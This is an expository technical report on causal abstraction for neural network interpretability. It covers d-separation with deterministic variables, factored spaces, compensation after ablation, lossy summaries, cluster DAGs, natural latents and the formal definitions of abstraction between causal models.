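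The rule is easier to apply if we enlarge $S$ first and then use ordinary d-separation. We add every deterministic variable whose direct causes are all in $S$, and repeat until none are left. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) presents D-separation in this form, and Mooij (2026) proves in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* that this form is equivalent to the original rule. In the chain of perfect copies, we start with $X$, add $A$ because $X$ is its only cause, and then add $B$. The enlarged set contains both ends of the path from $A$ to $B$, so $A$ and $B$ are independent given $X$. We can't derive this from ordinary d-separation alone, because it never separates two variables joined by an arrow.

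Pearl and colleagues report that the rule is complete, meaning that it finds every independence that must hold if we know the graph and which variables are deterministic. But when we fix a network's whole input, the enlarged set contains every unit, so every pair of units is independent however the units are connected. D-separation therefore predicts the independences correctly, but we can't infer the graph from them.

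D-separation is more informative about networks with few connections. If a unit takes input from only two others, it becomes constant once we fix those two, even if the rest of their layer varies. In a densely connected layer, each unit takes input from the whole previous layer, so D-separation only implies that a unit is constant once we fix that whole layer.

D-separation also doesn't depend on which functions the units compute. In the two-unit layer, fixing $x_2$ alone makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ independent, because $h_2$ is always 0 when $x_2$ is 1, and $h_1$ is always 0 when $x_2$ is −1. D-separation doesn't imply this independence, because the path $h_1 \leftarrow x_1 \rightarrow h_2$ is still open. The units would be dependent if $x_1$ had a wider range of values, so finding the independence requires knowing both the functions and the possible inputs.

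### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the causal graph with a set of independent sources of variation in order to handle summaries, such as the mean $Y$ of a list of numbers $X$. Let $Z$ be a noisy measurement of the mean. Once we know the mean, the list gives no more information about $Z$. Once we know the list, the mean gives no more information about $Z$, because we can calculate the mean from the list. But $Z$ does depend on the list and the mean taken together. Under d-separation, the first two independences would imply that $Z$ is independent of both together, so no causal graph has exactly these independences.

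Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation fails on this example too. But it seems to succeed under the 1989 definition, because a path is blocked if what we know determines one of its ends, and the list determines the mean. The two-unit layer is a better example of what D-separation misses.

A factored space is a set of possible outcomes in which each outcome combines one value from each of several factors:

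$$\Omega = \Omega_1 \times \Omega_2 \times \cdots \times \Omega_n$$

In the two-unit layer, the factors are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and there are four outcomes. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of $A$ given that $Z = z$, written $\mathcal{H}(A \mid z)$, is the smallest set of factors that determines $A$ among the outcomes where $Z = z$ and whose values, among those outcomes, don't restrict the values of the factors outside the set. For example, if we learn that two coins match, the history of the first coin includes the second, because each now determines the other.

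Two variables $A$ and $B$ are structurally independent given $Z$ if their histories never overlap:

$$\mathcal{H}(A \mid z) \cap \mathcal{H}(B \mid z) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every value } z$$

The main theorem is that $A$ and $B$ are structurally independent given $Z$ if and only if they are conditionally independent given $Z$ under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This excludes independence that holds only for particular probabilities. For example, when we toss two fair coins, the first result is independent of whether the coins match. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the probability of a match is 0.51 when the first coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails. The independence for fair coins is not structural, because both variables depend on the first coin and so their histories overlap.

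We can check the two-unit layer by listing the histories:

| Known | History of $h_1$ | History of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1, x_2$ |
| $x_1 = 1$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |
| $x_1 = -1$ | none | none |
| $x_2 = 1$ | $x_1$ | none |
| $x_2 = -1$ | none | $x_1$ |

The units are structurally independent given $x_2$, because their histories don't overlap for either value of $x_2$. They are not structurally independent given $x_1$, because their histories overlap when $x_1$ is 1. Both results agree with the direct calculation, including the independence that D-separation missed.

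For a language model, the factors are hard to find. The words of a text aren't independent, and nobody has a list of independent choices that generate all the text a model might read. We can always treat the whole input as a single factor, but then all units that vary have the same history. Two units are then structurally independent only if, for each value of what we know, at least one of them is constant, which is the trivial kind of independence again. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them, but they don't develop it.

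Factored spaces don't remove the need for interventions either. If $A$ and $B$ are perfect copies of $X$, both have the history $X$, whether $B$ copies $X$ directly or copies $A$.

### Attention heads in the same layer

In a transformer, the attention heads in one layer all read the same residual stream, and none of them reads another's output. The causal graph therefore has a fork from the stream to the heads and no arrows between the heads.

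If the residual stream is fixed at the current position and all earlier ones, the heads' outputs are constants, so they are trivially independent. Fixing the stream only at the current position does not guarantee independence, because two heads may both copy information from an earlier word, and their outputs will then vary together as that word changes. Across ordinary prompts, heads in the same layer can be strongly correlated, and training may have given them similar or complementary functions.

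The wiring guarantees that overwriting one head's output leaves the output of every other head in that layer unchanged, on every prompt and for any weights. This fact about interventions is much more useful than the conditional independence, and a researcher can rely on it without running an experiment. It doesn't extend to later layers, because they read a stream that the intervention has changed.

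### When later layers compensate

Researchers often study a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on some other text. Other components sometimes make up for part of the loss, as they did when McGrath and colleagues disabled layer 18. They found this compensation even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to encourage backup components. Most ablations affected only a few later layers.

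*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports tests of individual heads in several models, including one on a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B. Compensation occurred for many heads in later layers, though it was imperfect. It even occurred for heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP could compensate. One explanation is that a transformer rescales the stream before producing its output, so removing one contribution changes the size of the others.

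One well-studied case is how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. This margin is normally 2.57. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the right name changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while keeping the original outputs of the backups their method had identified. The margin then fell sharply, which confirms that changes in the backups had been preserving the margin.

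None of this violates the causal Markov condition or the assumption that mechanisms are separate. Suppose a component $A$ and a later component $B$ contribute to an output $Y$ as follows:

$$B = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}A, \qquad Y = A + B$$

Normally $A$ is 2, so $B$ is 0 and $Y$ is 2. If we set $A$ to 0, $B$ rises to 1 and $Y$ falls only to 1, so the drop in $Y$ is half of $A$'s contribution. The equation for $B$ stays the same, and $B$ changes because its input changed, as any effect of $A$ should. By the argument about parallel heads, a backup head can change its output only if it is in a later layer than one of the heads we removed.

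Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that real compensation works much like this. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved those neurons by degrees from their normal value to their value on the partner statement. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value and −1 at the partner's, a later component $r$ contributes approximately

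$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

to the correct verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ is fixed. Where it is negative, the component's contribution rises as the original signal weakens, as $B$'s does. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at values in between with a median error of at most 9% of each component's range.

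The high share of negative slopes may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" or "false". The straight line only approximates the response within the neurons' normal range, and the response levels off beyond it. But even a component that switched on suddenly below some threshold would compute the same function before and after the ablation. The experiments give no reason to think that a network reorganises when a part is missing.

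Compensation does make it unreliable to judge a component's importance by removing it alone. In the small model above, removing $B$ has no effect, because $B$ is normally 0, and removing $A$ shows only half of what $A$ contributes. If $B$ were $2 - A$, then $Y$ would be 2 whatever $A$ was. This is another failure of faithfulness, and here intervening on $A$ alone doesn't reveal it, because $A$'s direct effect and its effect through $B$ cancel. To see that $A$ matters, we have to change $A$ while holding $B$ at 0.

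Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

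## When does a coarser description keep the independence found in the detailed one?

Merging the values of a variable can destroy an independence that holds in the detailed model. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, describe two insurance companies that sell three plans and have half the customers each. The company $Z$ affects whether a claim succeeds, $Y$, only through the customer's plan $X$, so the causal graph is the chain $Z \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$.

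| Plan | Price | Share of customers at $z_1$ | Share of customers at $z_2$ | Chance that a claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | cheap | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| $x_2$ | cheap | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| $x_3$ | expensive | 50% | 50% | 90% |

If we know a customer's plan, learning the company doesn't help us predict the claim, so $X$ screens off $Z$ from $Y$. Suppose an analyst records only whether the plan is cheap or expensive. Four in five of the cheap plans at $z_1$ are $x_1$, so a claim on a cheap plan there succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At $z_2$ the proportions are reversed and the probability is 0.26. Knowing the company now helps us predict the claim, because it is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has.

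We can calculate how much dependence a summary leaves behind. Let $s$ be a value of the summary, here "cheap". Because $Z$ and $Y$ are independent given the exact plan,

$$P(z, y \mid s) - P(z \mid s)\,P(y \mid s) = \mathrm{Cov}_{X \mid s}\big(P(z \mid X),\; P(y \mid X)\big)$$

The covariance on the right is the average of the product of the two probabilities minus the product of their averages, over the cheap plans. Across both companies, a cheap plan is equally likely to be $x_1$ or $x_2$. The probability that the customer is with $z_1$ is 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. The probability of success is 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. The average product is 0.37 and the product of the averages is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.12.

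The covariance is zero if either probability is the same for both cheap plans. This would happen if the two plans paid out equally often, or if both companies sold them in the same proportions. Equal payout rates would be a property of the plans themselves, but the proportions could stop being equal if one company changed its marketing.

### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim trace the failure to a requirement called the abstract invariance condition, under which two detailed values may share a summary only if they have the same effects downstream. Let $\tau$ be the function that summarises a detailed state, and let $F(v, u)$ be the result of computing every variable once from the values in $v$ and the noise $u$. The condition is

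$$\text{if } \tau(v) = \tau(v'), \text{ then } \tau(F(v, u)) = \tau(F(v', u)) \text{ for every } u$$

When the condition holds, the summary of each effect is a function of its causes' summaries and some noise. In the insurance model, $Y$ would then depend only on the price category and on noise unrelated to the company. The derivation for the two clerks' notebooks would also apply here, so the price category would screen off $Z$ from $Y$.

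The condition is stricter than conditional independence requires. Suppose the analyst merged $x_1$ and $x_3$, two plans that each pay out 90% of the time. Each plan has its own noise term in the model, so a particular claim might succeed under $x_1$ and fail under $x_3$, which violates the condition. But both plans have the same chance of success, so the merged variable still screens off $Z$ from $Y$.

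Many familiar summaries violate the condition. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of total cholesterol, which adds a type that lowers the risk of heart disease (HDL) to one that raises it (LDL). Two patients with the same total can therefore face different risks, and "raise total cholesterol by ten" does not describe a single intervention. Xia and Bareinboim add that the condition is usually hard to verify because nobody has the true mechanisms. For a neural network, we have its mechanisms, so we can at least test the condition on samples of activations.

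### Projected abstractions

Xia and Bareinboim fix this by keeping the lossy summary and changing the high-level model. They split the plan into an observed part, the price category, and an unobserved part, which records which cheap plan it is. The unobserved part becomes a noise term, and the model computes $Y$ from both parts. The noise term's distribution depends on the company. It is $x_1$ with probability 0.8 at $z_1$ and 0.2 at $z_2$, so the new graph needs an arrow from $Z$ to $Y$. They call the result a projected abstraction.

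The high-level intervention "set the plan to cheap" now needs a definition, because it could mean $x_1$ or $x_2$. Xia and Bareinboim define it as a random draw from the cheap plans, in the proportions usual for that company. Under this definition, giving everyone a cheap plan makes claims succeed with probability 0.74 at $z_1$ and 0.26 at $z_2$, or 0.5 overall. (The paper prints 0.596, having weighted the companies 0.7 and 0.3 although its model makes them equally common.)

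The same idea gives rules for redrawing any graph. If a merged variable $X$ lies in a chain $Z \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$, we add an arrow from $Z$ to $Y$. If $X$ is a common cause of $Z$ and $Y$, the lost detail still affects both, so we join them with a two-headed arrow, which stands for correlated noise. If the noise terms of $Z$ and $X$ were already correlated and $X$ causes $Y$, the noise of $Y$ becomes correlated with both. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, under their definition of a coarse intervention, a model built this way agrees with the detailed one on every question about observations, interventions or counterfactuals that can be stated in terms of the coarse variables.

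Adding an arrow from company to claim keeps the predictions correct but gives up the screening off. It also makes the arrows harder to interpret. Such an arrow would normally mean that the company influences claims other than through the plan, and in the detailed model it has no such influence. The 0.74 depends on the company's sales as well as on how the plans work, so it would change if $z_1$ began to sell more of $x_2$, even if neither plan changed.

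### Grouping variables without merging their values

The insurance analyst merged the values of one variable. We can also make a model coarser by grouping several variables into one, and Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, treat the two operations separately. In one of their examples, about how restaurant dishes affect body weight, a dish's carbohydrate, fat and protein can be grouped into a single variable with three components without losing any information. Replacing the three numbers with calories, at 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat, merges values. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both come to 36 calories, so using calories is safe only if those two amounts affect weight equally.

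A cluster DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a causal graph in which each node is a group of variables and the arrows never form a loop. In *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024), there is an arrow from one cluster to another if any member of the first directly causes any member of the second. A missing arrow is therefore a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out every direct cause from the first cluster to the second, while an arrow permits many patterns of arrows between the members. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) uses this to speed up the search for a detailed graph. If two clusters of ten variables each have no arrow between them, the search can discard a hundred possible connections before testing any data.

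Independences carry over from the cluster graph to the detailed graph. If d-separation, the path-tracing test for independence, separates two clusters given a third in the cluster graph, it also separates their members given all the members of the third in the detailed graph. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021) proves this for one kind of cluster by checking each way a path through the cluster could be blocked. *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025) makes it true by definition, counting two clusters as separated only if their members are separated in every detailed graph that fits the clusters.

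The detailed graph may contain further independences that the cluster graph doesn't imply. Suppose a cluster $C$ has two members, $C_1$ and $C_2$, with no connection between them, and that the detailed arrows are

$$A \rightarrow C_1, \qquad C_2 \rightarrow B$$

No path joins $A$ and $B$ in the detailed graph, so they are independent whether or not we know $C$. The cluster graph is the chain $A \rightarrow C \rightarrow B$, which wrongly suggests that $A$ influences $B$. If we add an arrow from $C_1$ to $C_2$, $A$ does influence $B$, but the cluster graph stays the same.

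Apparent colliders can mislead in the same way. Suppose $A$ causes only $C_1$, $B$ causes only $C_2$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are not connected. Grouping $C_1$ and $C_2$ into $C$ gives the cluster graph $A \rightarrow C \leftarrow B$, but learning $C$ does not make $A$ and $B$ dependent. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) therefore adds a label to certain triples of clusters. The label records whether the middle cluster connects the outer two when we don't know its value, connects them when we do, or never connects them.

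Some groupings produce loops even though the detailed graph has none. In the chain $V_1 \rightarrow V_2 \rightarrow V_3$, putting $V_1$ and $V_3$ in one cluster creates arrows from that cluster to $V_2$ and back. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) extends the separation test to such groupings. It also proves that if we don't know how many variables a cluster contains, assuming it contains three never leads to a false conclusion.

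Independences carry over from clusters because knowing a cluster's value means knowing the value of every variable in it. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that cluster DAGs correspond to abstractions that map the values of each group one-to-one onto the values of the high-level variable. In the insurance example, every variable is its own cluster, so the cluster graph is the original chain. Once the analyst merges the two cheap plans, that chain implies an independence that does not hold. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) prove that this can happen whenever the abstract invariance condition fails.

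We can group each layer of a feedforward network into one cluster, which gives a chain of layers. The chain correctly implies that the output is independent of the input given any layer in between. But a variable made of a thousand activations is no easier to understand than the activations themselves, so a useful high-level model of a network also has to merge values.

### Adding up many cells

Sums and averages are the most common ways to merge values. In *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*, Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026) study how summing and averaging affect conditional independence in genetics. Cells produce RNA from their active genes, and many laboratories pool the RNA from all the cells in a sample and measure the totals. Researchers then apply causal discovery methods to these totals, although the causes operate inside individual cells.

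Suppose a gene $G$ regulates two others, $A$ and $B$, which are independent given $G$ within each cell. Let $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $\bar{G}$ be the totals over all the cells in a sample. Luo and colleagues prove that $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are independent given $\bar{G}$ if and only if, for every pair of totals $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{G \mid \bar{G}}\big(P(\bar{A} = \bar{a} \mid G),\; P(\bar{B} = \bar{b} \mid G)\big) = 0$$

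Here $G$ is the full list of the gene's levels in the individual cells. This is the same covariance as in the insurance example, with the list of levels in place of the exact plan and the total in place of the price category.

Suppose the levels of $G$ in a sample of two cells add up to 2. Either both cells are at level 1, or one is at 2 and the other at 0. If $A$ and $B$ switch on only at level 2, both are off in the first case, and both are on in one of the cells in the second. We can then tell from the total of $A$ which case we are in, and therefore what the total of $B$ is. But if $A$ and $B$ respond in proportion to $G$, both cases give the same expected totals, and knowing the total of $A$ doesn't help us predict the total of $B$.

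The proportional case generalises. If $A = \alpha G + \varepsilon_A$ and $B = \beta G + \varepsilon_B$ in each cell, with independent noise, the totals are

$$\bar{A} = \alpha \bar{G} + \bar{\varepsilon}_A, \qquad \bar{B} = \beta \bar{G} + \bar{\varepsilon}_B$$

Once $\bar{G}$ is fixed, only the two noise totals vary, and they are independent. Linear systems therefore keep the conditional independence when we add up their parts, but nonlinear systems generally lose it.

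Luo and colleagues describe linearity as necessary for recovering causal relations from totals, but their own covariance condition is slightly less strict. If $B$ responds linearly to $G$, the distribution of $\bar{B}$ is the same for every list of levels with the same total. The covariance is then zero, and the independence remains however $A$ responds.

The table gives the reported precision of tests for the conditional independence in a fork like this one, before and after aggregation. The tests come from simulations with 1,000 runs per setting.

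| Relation within a cell | Summary | Before aggregation | After aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | mean | 0.943 | 0.932 |
| linear | median | 0.960 | 0.256 |
| nonlinear | mean | 0.846 | 0.402 |
| nonlinear | median | 0.865 | 0.617 |

The independence was almost fully preserved only when both the relation and the summary were linear. Summarizing by the median doesn't preserve it even when the relation is linear, because the median level of $G$ doesn't determine the expected median of $A$.

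Luo and colleagues then looked at four pooled datasets and four single-cell datasets, and found that the relation between most pairs of genes was far from linear. This is indirect evidence about the mechanisms, because the fitted curves describe how two genes vary together, and other genes may affect that. The pooled RNA sequencing data were also on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line with an offset looks curved. Still, switch-like responses are common enough in biology that linearity would be a surprising default. The units of a neural network are nonlinear by design, so a researcher who averages activations over many positions in a text has no general reason to expect the averages to keep the independences of the individual values.

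### When the discarded details are local

The insurance summary failed because the lost detail was connected to both the company and the claim. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the opposite case, in which the discarded detail is unrelated to anything far away. For example, the voltages in one corner of a computer chip fluctuate slightly, but distant parts of the chip respond only to whether each voltage stands for 0 or 1.

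Let $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ be the detailed states of three distant parts of a system, and let $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$ be their summaries, each computed from its own part. Wentworth assumes that the detailed states are independent given the summaries:

$$P(l_1, l_2, l_3) = P(h_1, h_2, h_3)\; P(l_1 \mid h_1)\; P(l_2 \mid h_2)\; P(l_3 \mid h_3)$$

All the dependence between the parts is in the first term. Dividing by $P(l_3)$, which equals $P(h_3)\,P(l_3 \mid h_3)$, gives

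$$P(l_1, l_2 \mid l_3) = P(h_1, h_2 \mid h_3)\; P(l_1 \mid h_1)\; P(l_2 \mid h_2)$$

Now suppose that $H_1$ and $H_2$ are independent given $H_3$. The first term on the right splits into $P(h_1 \mid h_3)\,P(h_2 \mid h_3)$, and we can collect everything about the first part in one factor and everything about the second in another:

$$P(l_1, l_2 \mid l_3) = \big[P(h_1 \mid h_3)\,P(l_1 \mid h_1)\big]\;\big[P(h_2 \mid h_3)\,P(l_2 \mid h_2)\big] = P(l_1 \mid l_3)\; P(l_2 \mid l_3)$$

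So the detailed states are independent too. For example, if two bits on the chip are independent given a third, the exact voltages that encode the first two are independent given the exact voltage that encodes the third.

The same assumption also lets us infer independence between summaries from independence between detailed states. Adding up the second equation over all the detailed states that share the summaries $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $P(h_1, h_2 \mid l_3) = P(h_1, h_2 \mid h_3)$. So if the detailed states of the first two parts are independent given the detailed state of the third, their summaries are independent given the third summary. When the discarded details are purely local, the two levels therefore have matching conditional independences. The insurance example violates the assumption because, even after we know that a plan is cheap, which plan it is still depends on the company.

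Wentworth extends the argument to interventions by also assuming that how an intervention affects distant parts depends only on the summary of the part we changed. Changing one part then affects the detailed state of a distant part exactly when it affects that part's summary. He concludes that any causal graph that correctly describes interventions on the summaries is also correct for the detailed parts.

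Taken literally, the assumption about interventions is often too strong. In a model of a fluid, pushing all the molecules in a small region into one corner leaves the region's density unchanged, but the fluid will not behave as we would predict from that density. In a weaker version of the assumption, Wentworth draws the detailed state at random from those that fit the summary, much as Xia and Bareinboim draw a cheap plan.

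The argument has other limits, most of which Wentworth lists himself. It applies only to parts that are far apart in graphs without loops. It also assumes that the summaries capture everything that passes between the parts. Wentworth gives examples, but no proof, to support the claim that useful summaries usually do this. Finally, the graph of the summaries fits the detailed parts, but other graphs may fit them too, including ones with superfluous arrows.

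In physical systems, noise along the way tends to wipe out fine detail. A feedforward network has no internal noise, so Wentworth's assumption is very demanding there. Suppose $L_1$ is the state of a whole layer and $L_2$ is the state of a later one. Under the assumption, $L_2$ is independent of $L_1$ given the two summaries. But $L_1$ determines $L_2$, so this independence can hold only if the summaries together determine $L_2$ completely. The assumption also implies that $L_2$ depends on the summaries only through its own summary, $H_2$, so $H_2$ alone would have to determine every activation in the later layer. A summary that discards any information about that layer violates the assumption, however many layers lie between the two. The assumption is more likely to hold for parts of a network that draw on separate inputs.

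### Natural latents

Many different summaries might make two parts of a system independent. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents who choose their own summaries can translate between those summaries. The agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between these quantities with a latent variable, which nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chose.

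A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, or in this report's terms, that $\Lambda$ screens off one from the other. The redundancy condition is that either observable alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two separate regions, each containing a great many molecules. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region alone, which gives redundancy. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the details of one region from those of the other, which gives mediation. Both conditions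 hold only approximately, as in most cases of interest.

The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. We prove the exact version for two observables. Let $\Lambda$ satisfy mediation and let $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ satisfy redundancy. The observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$. It must therefore be constant given $\Lambda$, so it is a function of $\Lambda$.

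If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, and Bob's satisfies mediation by assumption, so his determines hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee the translation. Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since the two are trivially independent given either one. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he picks, so each observable alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

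For the approximate version, they measure the errors in bits. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are exactly independent given the latent. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty that remains about the redundant latent after we see one observable. With two observables, the uncertainty about the redundant latent given the mediating one is then at most

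$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are exactly independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the two majorities almost always match, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with one bit beforehand.

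The bound can also be too weak to be useful. If two clerks each copy a coin toss with an error rate of 0.1, the coin satisfies mediation, but one notebook leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The bound on translation is then 0.94 bits, nearly the full one bit in the coin toss. With a hundred clerks in two groups of fifty, the majority in either group would almost always be right, and the coin would be very nearly a natural latent between the groups. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables this way because their bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

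Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that shared value. The two notebooks don't meet this condition. Every combination of entries is possible, so the only functions that always agree are constants, and knowing a constant does not make the notebooks independent.

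### What follows for a trained network

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents will help people translate between human concepts and those of AI systems. A network could take Bob's place. Its activations would be the latent, and parts of the world, or of its input, would be the observables. The theorem then guarantees a translation if the network predicts those observables correctly, its activations satisfy mediation, and a natural latent exists.

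However, a network can meet these requirements without computing anything like the human concept. If it only stores a complete record of one region of a gas, its activations satisfy mediation, since $X_1$ always does. They also determine the temperature, because anyone could calculate it from the record. The theorem guarantees only that some function from activations to temperature exists. That function may be very complicated and depend on every unit, and the network may never compute it.

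Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many different minds will come to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, in the sense that every other such variable determines it. This is a reason to expect that a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will keep only that variable. They present this as an intuitive expectation and don't prove it. They also cite evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations, but most of these networks were trained on similar collections of human text and photographs, which could explain much of the similarity.

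Finally, the conditions for a natural latent concern only probabilities. Even if we can read the temperature from a network's activations, we have to intervene to find out whether the network uses it, as with the carry pattern in addition.

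## What makes a simple algorithm a causal abstraction of a network?

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening and summarising always give the same result in either order. To write this in symbols, let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ turns each complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If $L_i$ is the state that the network reaches under the intervention $i$, the condition is

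$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ on which } \omega \text{ is defined}$$

Mathematicians call this a commuting condition. Giving the network an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary correct answers too.

Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers in two steps, and the network has two hidden units and copies the first one to its output:

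$$\text{algorithm:}\quad S = x + y, \qquad O = S + z$$

$$\text{network:}\quad h_1 = x + y + z, \qquad h_2 = x + y - z, \qquad O = h_1$$

Both give the right total for every input. Neither unit equals $S$, but their average does, because $z$ cancels out. Whether the algorithm is an abstraction of the network depends on what happens when we change that average, and on which maps $\tau$ and $\omega$ we may use. It took several attempts to find a good rule for which maps to allow.

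### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, wanted to know when two models of the same system, such as a model of gas molecules and a model of temperature and pressure, agree about the effects of interventions. Their models include a list of allowed interventions and a probability distribution for the noise, so their condition compares distributions:

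$$\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed } i$$

If suitable maps exist, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. Every allowed high-level intervention must correspond to at least one possible low-level intervention. The map $\omega$ must also preserve order. For example, removing one of a room's two light bulbs is part of removing both, and the high-level counterparts of these interventions must not reverse that relation.

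Averages sometimes meet the condition. Suppose that several quantities $X_j$ have linear effects on several quantities $Y_i$. If each $X_j$ has the same total effect on the $Y_i$, a model of only the average $X$ and the average $Y$ is an exact transformation. If the total effects differ, the effect of raising the average $X$ by one depends on which $X_j$ change, as with total cholesterol.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this definition is too permissive. Take two unrelated models, such as one of a thermostat and one of an election. Suppose the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and the noise in each model takes a single value with certainty. Each model then has only one possible outcome, and we can map either outcome to the other, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. Xia and Bareinboim describe a less extreme case, in which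 the high-level model is missing a causal link but still satisfies the definition.

Beckers and Halpern therefore require a match for every distribution of the low-level noise, and call the result a uniform transformation. They prove this is equivalent to a condition without probabilities, in which each low-level noise value has a high-level counterpart and the two models agree for each such pair. This condition suits neural networks, which have no internal noise.

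The free choice of $\omega$ causes another problem. Suppose that in one model $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and in another the two variables are unconnected. We can intervene on the first model only by setting $X_1$, and on the second only by setting both variables to the same value. If $\omega$ matches "set $X_1$ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for other values, matched interventions always give the same result in both models. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although $X_1$ affects $X_2$ only in the first.

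Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. Each low-level intervention leaves a set of low-level states possible. If $\tau$ maps that set exactly onto the states that some high-level intervention leaves possible, the high-level intervention is its counterpart. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no counterpart. Beckers and Halpern also require every high-level state to be the summary of some low-level state, which stops the high-level model from adding details that the low-level model lacks. A high-level model that meets these requirements is a $\tau$-abstraction of the low-level model.

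A strong $\tau$-abstraction must also have a low-level counterpart for every possible high-level intervention. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a 100 by 100 pixel image, summarised by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each half has 5,000 pixels and they share 2,500, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. We can set both counts together, but no change to the pixels corresponds to setting one count and leaving the other completely free, so the summary is a $\tau$-abstraction for interventions on both counts but not a strong one.

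A moving object's kinetic and potential energy raise a similar difficulty, because both depend on its mass. If we set only the mass, every combination of the two energies is still possible for some speed and height, so under the rule for $\omega$, the intervention counts as doing nothing. But changing the mass of an object with a given speed and height changes both energies. The energies form a $\tau$-abstraction only if we disallow setting the mass by itself.

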